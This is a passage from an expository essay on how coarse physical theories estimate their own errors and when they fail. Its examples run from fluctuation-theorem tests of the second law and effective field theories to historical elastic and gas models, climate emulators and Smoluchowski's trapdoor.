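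The team analysed 540 runs, too few to compare each value of S with its negative, so they tested a summed version of the theorem, in which the number of entropy-consuming runs divided by the number of entropy-producing runs equals the average of e^(−S) over the producing runs. The two sides agreed to within statistical error. At very short times, almost as many runs consumed entropy as produced it. The ratio fell towards zero over three seconds, but an occasional run still had negative work after two seconds. Sevick and colleagues put the longest entropy-consuming runs at two to three seconds. In those runs, heat from the water had done work on the trap.

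### Was it a violation?

The team presented the result as demonstrating violations of the second law, and two groups of physicists objected the same summer. Nieuwenhuizen and Allahverdyan (2002), in *Comment on "Experimental violations of the second law of thermodynamics"*, argued that the law concerns average entropy production because it concerns the average heat exchanged between a system and its surroundings. The measured average was positive, so in their view the data confirmed the law. They added that they knew of no formulation that required entropy production to be positive in every run.

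Tasaki, Terasaki and Monnai, in *Comment on "Experimental Demonstration of Violations of the Second Law"*, also took the law to be about averages, and pointed out that the bead does no net work on average. They attributed the odd runs to the bead's starting position. If random motion has carried the bead ahead of the trap's centre, the bead pulls the trap forward when the trap starts moving, and does work on it until the bead has fallen back to its new resting position behind the centre. On their account, the experiment had recorded ordinary equilibrium fluctuations of position.

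In their 2005 paper, Wang and colleagues use a stronger version of the second law, in which every reversed path has zero probability, but they also write that the law strictly applies only to large systems over long times. They say the bead's behaviour would be a violation in a larger system. *Brownian-motion approach to statistical mechanics* (2025) likewise argues that the theorem does not conflict with the second law, because the law applies to macroscopic systems. If so, the law did not apply to the bead, and "violation" was the wrong word even by the experimenters' own standard.

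Gyftopoulos (2007) raised a more radical objection in *Comments on Violations of the Second Law*. He holds that every system in every state, even a single particle, has an entropy that is not statistical, and that classical mechanics can't account for thermodynamics at all. He concludes that neither the theorem nor its experimental confirmation can be correct. This goes too far, because the team measured the work and its frequencies matched the prediction, whether or not W/T is called entropy.

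The 2002 critics accepted those frequencies but disagreed with the experimenters about what the law covers. They are right about the averaged law. But many textbooks state, without mentioning averages, that the entropy of an isolated system never falls, and anyone who applies that version to a bead and its water for two seconds will sometimes be wrong. The wording has since softened, and Salazar gives "apparent violation" as the common term.

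### Later tests

Carberry, Reid and colleagues (2004), in *Fluctuations and Irreversibility*, tested the theorem without summing over all values of S. They let a bead settle in a weak trap, suddenly more than doubled the trap's strength, and tracked the bead, which tended to move closer to the centre. Here S is positive if the bead ends up nearer the centre than it started and negative if it ends up farther away. They collected 3,300 runs and sorted them by S. For runs of 26 milliseconds, they plotted the logarithm of P(S)/P(−S) against S, which should give a straight line of slope 1. The measured slope was 0.98 ± 0.04. The distribution of S had a sharp peak at zero and was clearly not Gaussian, so the agreement does not depend on S being Gaussian.

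A sceptic could object that such experiments test only the standard model of a bead in water, which treats the molecules as a viscous drag plus random kicks and already implies the theorem. Sevick and colleagues concede this for plain water, but report that the theorem also held in a later experiment with a viscoelastic fluid, which responds to past as well as present motion. Nobody had yet derived the theorem from the equations for such a fluid.

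By 2025 the basic results were no longer in doubt. *A brief introduction to fluctuation theorems* (Martins, Malavazi and colleagues, 2025) lists confirmations in electrical circuits, torsion pendulums and single-electron devices, and gives instructions for repeating the optical-trap experiments in teaching laboratories. Current work uses or extends the theorems. *Entropy production and non-Gaussianity of fast processes at weak damping* (2025) develops a way to estimate entropy production from the recorded paths of levitated nanoparticles. *Entropy production decomposition and fluctuation theorems under continuous feedback* (2026) covers systems in which a controller repeatedly measures a particle and responds, and checks the results by simulation. The simulations keep the typical entropy production near 1 because entropy-consuming runs would be too rare to sample well at much higher values.

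Salazar considers a wide class of quantum systems in which the ratio formula can fail, although e^(−S) still averages to 1. In 17 of 1,000 randomly generated models, more than half of the runs consumed entropy (counting each run with zero production as half), and the highest share was 55%. Average entropy production was still not negative in any of the models, because e^(−S) averages to 1.

### The error at each size and duration

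Tasaki and colleagues derive the dragged bead's mean entropy production from its size and speed, the viscosity of the water and the strength of the trap. Because the entropy production has a Gaussian distribution, its mean also determines the share of runs that consume entropy. The figures below use their values for the 2002 experiment.

| Time since the trap set off | Mean entropy production | Share of runs that have consumed entropy |
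|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.55 | 30% |
| 1 second | 2.1 | 15% |
| 2 seconds | 7.3 | 2.8% |
| 3 seconds | 15 | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 89 | about 1 in 10¹¹ |

About 15 of the 540 runs should still be negative after two seconds, and about 2 after three seconds, which fits what the team saw.

Larger systems run against the second law less often, just as longer trials do, because the entropy production of independent parts adds up. When a hundred such beads are dragged for one second, their total entropy production has a mean of 207 units and is negative about once in 10²⁴ trials. When the cup of coffee gives 1,000 joules to the air, about 4 × 10²² units of entropy are produced, and the reverse flow is less likely by a factor with nearly 2 × 10²² digits.

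The fine theory therefore predicts how often the coarse one will fail. If the distribution of entropy production is Gaussian, someone who can accept one exception in a hundred can rely on the strict second law once the mean passes about 11. For one exception in a million, the mean must be about 45, which the dragged bead reaches after about six seconds.

These thresholds are in units of entropy, and Wang and colleagues stress that the theorem does not determine the corresponding times or lengths. Those depend on the equations of motion and the starting state. For example, if the trap moved at half the speed, the mean after two seconds would be a quarter as large, and 17% of runs, instead of 2.8%, would still be consuming entropy.

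## Can a theory say where its own predictions stop holding?

The fluctuation theorem gives the error of the strict second law, but using it requires the finer theory of molecules. Often a system's finer theory is unknown, or nobody can calculate with it. Physicists then use effective field theories, coarse theories whose error they can estimate without the finer one.

Penco (2020), in *An Introduction to Effective Field Theories*, lists three ingredients. The physicist first chooses what to describe, usually the particles light enough to appear at the energy of interest. Next comes a list of every interaction among them that the symmetries of the problem allow. The list is infinite, so the last ingredient is a small number that ranks its entries. In the simplest case this is

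Q = energy of the process / breakdown scale,

where the breakdown scale is the energy at which something the theory leaves out, such as a heavier particle, begins to matter. Each interaction contributes in proportion to some power of Q. A physicist who needs more precision keeps more powers, and only a finite number of interactions contribute up to any given power.

Symmetries determine much of what an effective theory predicts. *Introduction to Effective Field Theories* (Manohar, 2018) uses them to explain why the sky is blue. An atom in the air has no net charge, so the simplest way for light to act on it involves the square of the light's electric or magnetic field. Each factor of the field brings one power of the light's frequency, so the strength of the interaction is proportional to the frequency squared, and the amount of scattered light is proportional to the frequency to the fourth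 power. Light of twice the frequency therefore scatters 16 times as strongly. This argument requires knowing the rough size of the atom, but nothing about its electrons.

### Fermi's theory of radioactive decay

In one common form of radioactivity, a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron and an antineutrino. In 1933 Enrico Fermi modelled this as four particles meeting at a single point, with one constant for the strength of the interaction. In the Standard Model, the present theory of elementary particles, a heavy particle called the W boson carries the interaction from one point to another. *Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories* (2025) therefore describes Fermi's theory as a coarse-grained version of the Standard Model at low energy. Fermi's theory also covers the decay of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron that was unknown when he wrote.

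Physicists state masses as energies, in units of GeV, and a proton has a mass of slightly less than 1 GeV. The W has a mass M of 80.4 GeV. It enters the calculation through the factor 1/(M² − p²), where p is the energy that the W carries in the process. When p is much smaller than M,

1/(M² − p²) = (1/M²) × (1 + p²/M² + p⁴/M⁴ + …).

Fermi's theory keeps only the first term. The muon's mass is 0.106 GeV, so in its decay the second term is at most (0.106/80.4)², or about 2 in a million. The table gives the error in this factor at higher energies. It ignores the W's short lifetime, which matters only close to 80 GeV.

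| Energy carried by the W | Error of Fermi's theory | Error after adding the next term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.106 GeV (muon decay) | 0.0002% | 3 parts in a trillion |
| 8 GeV | 1% | 0.01% |
| 40 GeV | 25% | 6% |
| 70 GeV | 76% | 57% |
| 100 GeV | 155% | 239% |

Each added term improves the prediction at energies below the W boson's mass but makes it worse at higher energies. Predictions there require a theory that includes the W.

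Fermi's theory was useful long before anyone knew the W's mass. As Manohar explains, the muon's lifetime of 2.2 microseconds fixes the theory's one constant, and the theory then predicts the energies and polarization of the emitted electrons without further adjustment. The constant has units of one over energy squared, so it also gives a rough estimate of the energy at which the theory breaks down, about 300 GeV. This estimate is nearly four times too high because the W interacts rather weakly, and a light particle that interacts weakly can produce the same constant as a heavy one that interacts strongly.

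Fermi's theory gives probabilities greater than one at high enough energies, which is impossible, so its own predictions show that it must fail by that point. But *Resurrecting the Standard Model Effective Field Theory interferences at colliders* (2025) points out that the theory stops being predictive at much lower energies, near the W's mass. The impossible probabilities therefore set only an upper limit on the energies at which the theory holds.

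Precise measurements at low energy can show earlier where a theory will stop holding. A measurement of muon decay accurate to one part in a million could detect the second term in the series and so reveal the W's mass. According to Manohar, physicists used this approach to find the mass of the Z boson, a neutral partner of the W, by measuring how a small asymmetry in electron scattering changed with energy.

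### When do heavy particles drop out?

In 1975 Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved the decoupling theorem, which explains why the method works so widely. According to Ecker's *Effective Field Theories*, when a theory has both light and heavy particles, the heavy ones have only two effects at energies far below their masses. They change the values of constants already in the theory of the light particles, and they add interactions that shrink as powers of energy divided by heavy mass.

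The strength of the electric force changes slightly with energy, and every kind of charged particle contributes to the change. In Manohar's worked example, at an energy equal to a tenth of a heavy particle's mass, the particle contributes only 0.2% of what it would at very high energies.

The theorem applies only if the light particles, once the heavy ones are removed, form a renormalizable theory, meaning one that is consistent with a finite number of constants. It must also be possible to raise the heavy mass without strengthening the heavy particle's interactions. The top quark, the heaviest known particle, fails the second condition because it gets its mass from its interaction with the Higgs field. A heavier top would interact more strongly with that field, and some of its effects at low energy would grow. Ecker treats separately the theories whose light particles exist because a symmetry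 is broken. These theories also have a useful expansion at low energy, but it follows different counting rules.

The constants of the coarse theory must also come from measurements at low energy. Manohar shows that if we instead fix the strength of the force between quarks at very high energy and calculate down to low energy, the proton's mass varies as the top quark's mass to the power 2/27. Doubling the top quark's mass would then make protons, and so steel, about 5% heavier. An engineer designing a bridge can ignore this effect because the design uses the measured weight of steel.

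### From neglected terms to an error bar

Suppose an effective theory predicts some quantity X as

X = X₀ × (c₀ + c₁Q + c₂Q² + c₃Q³ + …),

where X₀ is the quantity's typical size and the coefficients c are pure numbers. If the breakdown scale is right, physicists expect the coefficients to be roughly one in size, an assumption they call naturalness. Someone who keeps the terms up to Q² then makes an error of about Q³.

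| Q | First neglected term | All neglected terms, if every coefficient is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 7.3 |

At Q = 0.2, the first neglected term accounts for nearly all of the error. At Q = 0.9, that term is 0.73, and the terms after it may add up to several times the prediction.

Most coarse models provide no way to estimate their own error. Manohar gives the example of a simple model of particles made of quarks, which predicts their properties to within about 25%. The model is not the first term of a series, so there is no next term to calculate, and its error can be estimated only by comparing it with experiment. The factory's maintenance log from the first section has the same limitation.

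"Roughly one" is too vague for a statistical forecast. Furnstahl, Klco and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying truncation errors in effective field theory*, made it precise with Bayes' rule, adapting a method Cacciari and Houdeau devised for the theory of quarks. They assume that all the coefficients come from one probability distribution of unknown width. The coefficients already calculated provide evidence about the width, which gives the probable size of the next coefficient.

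In the simplest version, if n coefficients are known and the largest has size C, the first neglected term is estimated as C times the next power of Q, and an error bar of that size holds with probability n/(n + 1). Each of n + 1 numbers from the same distribution is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the next coefficient is larger than all the known ones is 1/(n + 1). With three known coefficients no larger than 1 and Q = 0.2, an error bar of 0.008 holds with probability 75%. For 95%, the error bar grows to 0.014. With only one known coefficient, the 95% error bar is ten times the estimated first neglected term, because the width of a distribution is hard to estimate from one number.

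### Do the error bars hold?

Furnstahl and colleagues applied the method to how protons scatter neutrons. The finer theory, of quarks, is known but very hard to use here, so nuclear physicists use an effective theory of protons, neutrons and pions. Pions are the light particles that carry the nuclear force over longer distances. Epelbaum, Krebs and Meißner had calculated the cross section, the effective target area that a proton presents to a neutron, repeatedly, including more terms each time. The table shows the results for neutrons of 96 MeV (0.096 GeV), where Q is 0.35. A symmetry makes the term proportional to Q vanish.

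| Highest power of Q kept | Cross section (millibarns) | 68% error bar | Change when the next term is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.8 | ±17 | −9.7 |
| 2 | 75.1 | ±3.8 | +3.2 |
| 3 | 78.3 | ±1.2 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 77.5 | ±0.40 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 78.0 | ±0.15 | not calculated |

The first three changes fall inside the error bar, and the fourth falls just outside it. The published figures for four energies allow 16 such comparisons. The change is within the 68% bar in 12 of them and within the 95% bar in 15, close to the expected counts of about 11 and 15. However, the comparisons at neighbouring energies are not independent. All 16 also compare the theory with its own next approximation, so they would not reveal an effect that is missing at every order.

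The change outside the 95% bar occurs at 50 MeV, where one coefficient is 3.5. Melendez, Wesolowski and Furnstahl (2018) found the likely cause in *Bayesian truncation errors in chiral effective field theory*, which extended the test to all energies up to 350 MeV and to other scattering measurements. The nuclear theory expands in two small numbers, one set by the particles' momentum and one by the pion's mass. Near 50 MeV the two are almost equal, and a single Q doesn't describe them well.

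Melendez and colleagues also found that the method can fail because of how physicists blur the nuclear force at very short distances. They have to blur it to get finite answers, but they choose the blurring length themselves. With a length of 0.9 femtometres (a femtometre is a millionth of a billionth of a metre), the coefficients had a common size. At 1.1 and 1.2 femtometres, the blurring removed part of the real pion force, and the coefficients became less consistent in size.

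### Inferring the breakdown scale

The same coefficients can reveal a wrong breakdown scale. If the assumed scale is too high, Q is too small, and the coefficients have to grow from one order to the next to produce the same changes in the prediction. They have to shrink if the scale is too low. The figures above assume a scale of 600 MeV, which gives coefficients of size 0.92, 0.86, 0.61 and 1.07 for the second to fifth powers of Q. The same cross sections would give 3.7, 6.9, 9.8 and 34 if we assumed 1,200 MeV, and 0.23, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.03 if we assumed 300 MeV. Applying Bayes' rule to the coefficients gives a probability for each possible scale, which is highest where the coefficients look most like draws from one distribution.

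Millican, Furnstahl and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Convergence Patterns Across Modern Nucleon-Nucleon Potentials*, did this for four families of nuclear forces and six kinds of scattering measurement, and found breakdown scales between 600 and 750 MeV for various forces calculated up to the fourth power of Q. For particles with a momentum of 300 MeV, Q is 0.5 if the breakdown scale is 600 MeV and 0.4 if it is 750 MeV, so the first neglected term, in Q⁵, is about 3% in the first case and 1% in the second.

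Only one of the four families gave estimates of the scale that agreed from one order to the next, and only at two of its blurring settings. With heavier blurring, that family's coefficients alternated between large and small, with average sizes of 0.40, 0.14, 0.9, 0.35 and 0.87 from the second power to the sixth. Heavier blurring suppresses the pion force, and the terms with even powers have to compensate. The inferred scale therefore depends partly on how physicists set up the calculation.

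*Scattering Observables from Few-Body Densities and Application in Light Nuclei* (Long, 2026) used these results to choose settings for a calculation of how lithium-6 nuclei scatter light. The predictions have uncertainties of about 6% and are in tension with experiment, and the reason can't be determined from the error bar alone.

Neglected terms also cause slight errors in an effective theory's constants, because the constants are found by fitting a theory that lacks those terms to data. The omission therefore affects a prediction twice, through the missing terms and through the fitted constants. Researchers who include both effects usually combine them as if they were independent. Carter, Furnstahl and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Neglecting correlations leads to misestimated model errors in EFT predictions*. They fitted a cubic polynomial to ten noisy data points generated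 from a known function, treating the missing fourth-power term as the source of error.

The two errors were correlated and largely cancelled, because the fitted constants shift to compensate when the missing term is larger than expected. The total uncertainty of the prediction was smaller than either part alone, so treating the errors as independent would have made the error bar too wide. This cancellation requires the predicted quantity to be closely related to the fitted data.

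### The Knudsen number

The same reasoning applies to a gas. The Knudsen number is the average distance a molecule travels between collisions, called the mean free path, divided by the size of the system. Fluid equations describe the flow when this number is small, and their derivation from hard spheres took the limit in which the number goes to zero.

In air at sea level, the mean free path is about 70 nanometres, so the Knudsen number is 0.00000007 for a wing one metre wide but 0.07 for a channel one micrometre wide. At an altitude of 100 kilometres, the mean free path is about 14 centimetres, so the Knudsen number for a spacecraft one metre wide is 0.14.

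The fluid equations are the first terms of an expansion in the Knudsen number. The Euler equations keep only the first term. Adding viscosity and heat conduction accounts for the second, so the remaining error is roughly the square of the Knudsen number.

A single Knudsen number for the whole flow can be misleading, however. A shock wave in front of a large spacecraft is only a few mean free paths thick, and the fluid equations fail inside it even if they work everywhere else. Hybrid simulations therefore calculate a local Knudsen number, such as the fraction by which the density changes over one mean free path. They solve the fluid equations where this number is small and follow a sample of molecules where it is large.

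The threshold depends on the error the user can accept. Suppose a program switches to simulating molecules where the local value reaches 0.05, meaning that the density changes by 5% over one mean free path. At the switch, the fluid equations are off by about 0.25% if the coefficient of the first neglected term is near one, and by 2.5% if it is ten. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 makes both errors 25 times smaller, but the program must then simulate molecules in more of the flow. The densities for this test come from the fluid model, so the model's own output can be used to find where it should be replaced.

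### Where the method fails

The method needs a gap between the energy of interest and the breakdown scale. In the effective theory of pions, Manohar estimates the corrections at about 1.4% for pions themselves, but at about 20% for kaons, which are three and a half times as heavy. In a turbulent river there are eddies of every size from the width of the channel down to about a millimetre, so there is no gap at which to cut the description. (Nuclear theory likewise runs out in the densest matter, where physicists combine it with calculations based on quarks.)

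Guessing the breakdown scale from a theory's constants is also risky. For Fermi's theory, the guess was nearly four times too high. The theory of pions contains a constant of 93 MeV. If that were the breakdown scale, the theory would fail even for a pion at rest, whose mass is about 140 MeV. A more careful estimate multiplies the constant by 4π, which gives about 1,200 MeV and is consistent with the theory's success.

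Coefficients can also be far from one, often because of a symmetry, so a term that is negligible for one prediction may be the largest for another. In a hydrogen atom, the force responsible for radioactive decay shifts the energy levels so little that almost any calculation can ignore it. But it is the main cause of the atom's slight difference from its mirror image, because the stronger forces are unchanged by mirror reflection.

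Two coefficients in the Standard Model are especially puzzling because they are far smaller than expected. Manohar writes that every theory is an effective theory, so the Standard Model should also break down at some scale, though nobody knows which. Most of the terms discussed so far shrink as that scale rises, but two grow. The square of the Higgs boson's mass should be about the square of the breakdown scale, and the energy density of empty space, or cosmological constant, should be about its fourth power. The Higgs has a mass of 125 GeV, so if the Standard Model held up to 10¹⁵ GeV, where some theories place the next new particles, the Higgs coefficient would have to be about 10⁻²⁶. The cosmological constant would need a coefficient of about 10⁻⁵⁸ even if the breakdown scale were only 1,000 GeV.

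Many physicists concluded that unknown particles, not far above the Higgs mass, must exist to keep that mass low. Manohar calls the usual argument for this "completely bogus". The large correction to the Higgs mass appears when physicists cut off the calculation at a chosen energy, which violates a symmetry of the theory. With the standard procedure, the correction is proportional to the Higgs mass itself. He accepts that real particles at a very high energy would produce large corrections if we calculated the Higgs mass from constants defined at that energy. But we can measure the mass directly, as the engineer weighs the steel. He adds that more than 40 years of searches based on naturalness have failed, and compares the problem to asking why the Sun and the Moon look almost the same size from Earth.

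This reply is convincing for predictions at low energy, because they use the measured Higgs mass and no unexplained cancellation affects them. It doesn't explain why the two coefficients are so small, and anyone who hopes to derive them from a finer theory still has to explain that. The failed searches show that naturalness alone is weak evidence for where a theory breaks down. The error bars for nuclear forces rest on better evidence, because physicists have calculated several successive coefficients and checked that they have similar sizes.

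## When has large-scale evidence overruled a finer model?

An effective theory comes with an estimate of the terms it neglects, but that estimate relies on the theory's basic assumptions. Physicists have often found mistakes in those assumptions by comparing a prediction based on the behavior of molecules with a measurement of a whole object, such as a metal bar or a volume of air.

### Elastic constants

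Poisson's ratio is the percentage by which a stretched bar thins divided by the percentage by which it lengthens. In the 1820s Claude-Louis Navier, Augustin-Louis Cauchy and Siméon Denis Poisson modelled solids as point-like molecules that attract or repel each other along the line between them. This model fixes the ratio at 1/4 for any isotropic solid, meaning one with the same properties in every direction.

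To see why, we can picture the forces as tiny springs pointing in all directions, with x, y and z as the components of one spring's direction. Two constants describe how an isotropic solid resists deformation. λ gives the pull along the y-axis when the solid is stretched along the x-axis and kept from thinning. μ gives the resistance to shear, which slants a square in the xy-plane.

1. Stretching the solid along the x-axis lengthens a spring in proportion to x². The spring's tension adds to the pull along the y-axis in proportion to y², so the spring contributes x²y² to λ.
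2. Shearing the solid lengthens the same spring in proportion to xy. Its tension resists the shear in proportion to xy, so it contributes x²y² to μ.
3. Every spring contributes equally to both constants, so λ = μ.
4. Poisson's ratio is λ/[2(λ + μ)], which is then 1/4.

In 1838 George Green proposed a coarse theory that made no assumption about molecules. It assumed only that a deformed solid stores energy and that the amount depends on the deformation, and it left the constants λ and μ independent. Crystals need more constants because their properties vary with direction. Hehl and Itin (2002) explain in *The Cauchy Relations in Linear Elasticity Theory* that the energy assumption leaves 21 independent constants, and that the molecular model adds six equations that reduce the number to 15.

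The molecular theory failed first for isotropic solids. According to Scholz (*E. Cartan's attempt at bridge-building between Einstein and the Cosserats*, 2018), increasingly precise experiments between the 1840s and the 1870s showed that a single elastic constant was not enough. Modern values of Poisson's ratio are about 0.3 for steel, 0.34 for copper and nearly 0.5 for rubber. If rubber's ratio were 1/4, as the theory predicted, it would be about as easy to squeeze into a smaller volume as to stretch, but it resists squeezing hundreds of times more strongly than stretching.

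Green's theory left both constants for experimenters to measure, so it could fit all of these values without predicting any of them. That makes its success less impressive, but an engineer who had a measured value was still right to use the theory.

The finer model failed because it assumed that molecules are points. In 1887 Woldemar Voigt modelled them with a shape and an orientation, so that they could twist each other as well as push and pull, and this produced the missing second constant. The argument over crystals lasted longer. According to *Cauchy relations in linear elasticity* (Itin, 2023), it ended in the early twentieth century, when experiments confirmed that some materials have all 21 independent constants.

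Hehl and Itin list three conditions under which the molecular result holds: the forces act along the lines between atoms, each atom is a centre of symmetry of the crystal, and the forces grow in proportion to small displacements. They give rock salt as an example of a crystal that meets the first condition. Itin and Hehl (2014) point out in *Irreducible decompositions of the elasticity tensor under the linear and orthogonal groups* that the six equations do not hold even approximately for most materials, but the size of the failure gives information about the forces between the molecules.

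Engineers can still run into the same restriction when they simulate cracks with bond-based peridynamics, a method in which each point of a solid interacts in pairs with all its neighbours within some distance. Trageser and Seleson (2019) show in *Anisotropic Two-Dimensional, Plane Strain, and Plane Stress Models in Classical Linear Elasticity* that the method imposes the six equations. An isotropic three-dimensional model therefore has a Poisson's ratio of 1/4, however fine the grid is.

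### The specific heats of air

Warming a gas by one degree takes more heat at constant pressure than at constant volume, because at constant pressure the gas also expands and pushes back its surroundings. The ratio of the two amounts depends on how many independent ways a molecule can hold energy. In classical mechanics, each way holds the same average energy, so if there are f of them, the ratio is (f + 2)/f.

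| Model of the molecule | Shares f | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Point that moves in three directions | 3 | 1.67 |
| Rigid dumbbell that does not spin about its own axis | 5 | 1.40 |
| Rigid body that moves in three directions and spins about three axes | 6 | 1.33 |
| Dumbbell that also vibrates along its length | 7 | 1.29 |

James Clerk Maxwell's mechanical theory of gases gave a ratio of specific heats of 1.33 for air, but the measured ratio is 1.40. The difference is easy to detect because the speed of sound depends on the square root of the ratio. At 20°C, a ratio of 1.33 implies a speed of 335 metres per second, but sound travels at 343.

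Making the model molecule more realistic by letting it vibrate made the prediction worse. A vibration holds both kinetic and potential energy, so it adds two shares and lowers the predicted ratio further. The rigid dumbbell gives the right ratio, but nothing in classical mechanics justified leaving out the other motions.

Quantum theory later supplied an explanation. A molecule can take up vibrational energy only in steps, and for nitrogen one step is more than eleven times the typical thermal energy at room temperature. Only about one molecule in 100,000 is vibrating at any moment, so vibration contributes almost nothing to the specific heat. Spinning the molecule about the line through its two atoms takes even more energy.

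This fault was deeper than the one in the elastic theory. Voigt could repair that theory by describing molecules better, but no classical description of air molecules would have given the right ratio. Anyone calculating the speed of sound in 1870 should have used the measured ratio, even though nobody could explain why the calculated one was wrong.

### Climate models that warm too fast

Climate scientists have faced a similar conflict since about 2020, but the evidence is less decisive. Their fine models, called Earth system models, simulate winds, clouds and ocean currents worldwide. These models can have up to millions of lines of code, according to *The role emulator models play in climate change projections*, by the research project CONSTRAIN. Their coarse models, called emulators, can calculate global temperature directly and may need only hundreds or thousands of lines.

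Two numbers summarise how much a climate model warms in response to carbon dioxide. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles. The transient climate response is the warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1% a year for about 70 years. It is smaller because the deep ocean is still warming at that point.

Some of the latest Earth system models are very sensitive. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) lists 31 of the latest models. Six have a transient response above 2.4°C, the top of the range considered very likely in the 2021 report of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research. None is below the bottom of that range, 1.2°C. According to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, the average of the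 new models has warmed about 25% faster than the real world over the past 55 years.

Earlier IPCC reports had also used emulators, but the 2021 report was the first to build its temperature projections explicitly from several lines of evidence. Half the weight went to Earth system models, after three published methods had used observed past warming to narrow their range. The other half went to an emulator with two layers, one for the surface and one for the deep ocean. Its surface layer follows an equation of the form

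C × (rate of change of T) = F − bT − k(T − D).

Here T is the warming of the surface, D is the warming of the deep ocean, and C is the heat capacity of the surface layer. F is the extra heating from greenhouse gases, bT is the extra heat a warmer planet sends to space, and k(T − D) is the heat that flows into the deep ocean. Doubling carbon dioxide makes F about 3.9 watts per square metre. If b is 1.3, the heat budget balances again when T and D both reach 3.9/1.3 = 3°C. If k is 0.9 and the deep ocean has barely warmed, the surface warms by only about 3.9/(1.3 + 0.9) = 1.8°C.

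These match the IPCC's central estimates. The IPCC gave equilibrium sensitivity a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. It set the emulator to reproduce the very likely ranges, ran it, and averaged its low, central and high results with those of the constrained models. For an intermediate emissions scenario, the resulting estimate of warming by 2081–2100 was 2.7°C above the 1850–1900 level, with a very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5°C.

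The IPCC had high confidence in its long-term projections because the different approaches agreed. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the panel's estimate of climate sensitivity also draws on the temperature record. Users set the emulator's climate sensitivity themselves, so the evidence against the hottest models comes from the observations, not from the emulator.

Emulators also have errors of their own. Jackson (2022), in *Errors in Simple Climate Model Emulations of Past and Future Global Temperature Change*, tested a two-layer emulator against Earth system models and found errors that could exceed 0.5°C in the intermediate scenario. In some periods, the errors for greenhouse gases and for aerosols (small airborne particles, many of which cool the climate) cancelled, which made the emulator look better than it was. (Statisticians have separate methods for estimating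 the error of a detailed simulator.)

Newer observations have changed the estimated transient response only slightly. Boardman and colleagues estimated the real response from observed warming since 1975, using the relationship between past warming and transient response across the models. With data up to 2019, they found 1.76°C. Including the record warm years 2023 and 2024 raised the estimate to 1.81°C, with a very likely range of 1.28 to 2.33°C.

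The relationship they used is loose. Two of the models have a transient response of about 2.6°C, but one warmed by 1.52°C over the period and the other by 0.96°C. One reason is that strong cooling from aerosols can hide a high sensitivity. Boardman and colleagues cite estimates of this cooling from 0.6 to 1.6 watts per square metre. If greenhouse gases add 3.5 watts, the net heating is between 1.9 and 2.9 watts. For the same observed warming, the lower figure implies a response about 50% stronger than the higher one does.

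Equilibrium sensitivity is even harder to determine, because the climate is not in equilibrium. Boardman and colleagues report recent estimates from 2.2°C, based on aerosol cooling, to 4.5°C, based on changes in how much sunlight the Earth reflects. Evidence from warm periods millions of years ago points to about 4°C.

In August 2026, Aris reported in *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official projections say* that the hot models were the accurate ones under a new grading method, and that existing policies would lead to 3.25°C of warming instead of 2.6°C. This is hard to reconcile with the result of Boardman and colleagues, whose data already include the record years, and a news report is weak grounds for overturning that result. A new generation of models may help settle the dispute. Their first runs took place in spring 2026, with initial results due later in the year (Carbon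 Brief, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, 2026).

For now, the IPCC's approach seems the best one for global temperature. The panel still used the hottest models to describe outcomes that are very unlikely but would be severe. *Climate simulations* (*Nature*, 2022) urged other researchers to weight models similarly. But as Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* explains, researchers who study local rainfall or daily extremes can't get those from a global average. They can instead use the IPCC's assessed warming to estimate when the world reaches 2°C, and the detailed models for the regional pattern at 2°C.

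### Smoluchowski's trapdoor

Physicists rejected the next device without having to build it. It consists of two chambers of gas with a tiny trapdoor between them that opens only to the left. Molecules from the right push the trapdoor open and pass through, while molecules from the left push it shut. Gas should therefore collect in the left chamber, and the pressure difference could drive an engine without fuel. Bennett (1987) gives the example of a pneumatic drill that would run on such a valve without a compressor.

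The second law forbids this, because the engine would turn the heat of a gas at a single temperature into work. In 1912 the physicist Marian Smoluchowski explained that the design ignores the door's own random motion. A door that a single molecule can push open must be very light, and its spring must be weak. Collisions soon give the door as much random motion as the molecules have, so it keeps swinging open by itself and lets molecules leak back.

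Once everything is at the same temperature, the leak exactly cancels the gain, because each motion is as likely as its reversal. Suppose a film shows a molecule pushing the door open, passing to the left and leaving the door swinging. Played backwards, it shows a molecule arriving from the left when the door happens to be open, slipping through and knocking it shut. The two events are equally likely, so equal numbers of molecules cross in each direction.

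In *Maxwell's Demon, Rectifiers, and the Second Law* (1991), Skordos and Zurek tested the idea in a computer simulation. They used 20 to 500 disks as molecules, moving in two flat chambers. The door slid between two stops, one at the opening and one inside the left chamber. The program's collision rules conserved energy when disks hit the door, but the program did not impose the second law.

The door did work as a valve when the experimenters imposed a large difference in density. With 500 molecules, 22 times as many crossed per second in the easy direction as in the hard one. With 100 molecules, the ratio was 17.

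When left alone, the door did not pump gas into the left chamber. In a run with 20 molecules, that chamber held 48.6% of them on average. The door takes up some of the space there, which alone should reduce the chamber's share to 48.4%. Skordos and Zurek also added a second, open hole to the wall. If the door had been pumping gas to the left, molecules would have flowed back through this hole, but no steady flow appeared.

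The program then cooled the door by repeatedly halving the door's speed whenever it was near its closed position and giving the lost energy back to the molecules. The door's average temperature fell to 11 kelvin while the gas stayed at 270, and the left chamber came to hold about 76% of the molecules. This doesn't break the second law, because keeping the door cold requires a refrigerator or a colder body.

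### When may a principle overrule a design?

In the cases of the metal bar and the air, measuring the disputed quantity settled the disagreement. A general principle gives less direct evidence about a particular device, because nobody has tested that device. Trusting the principle means judging that an unnoticed mistake in the design is more likely than an exception to the principle.

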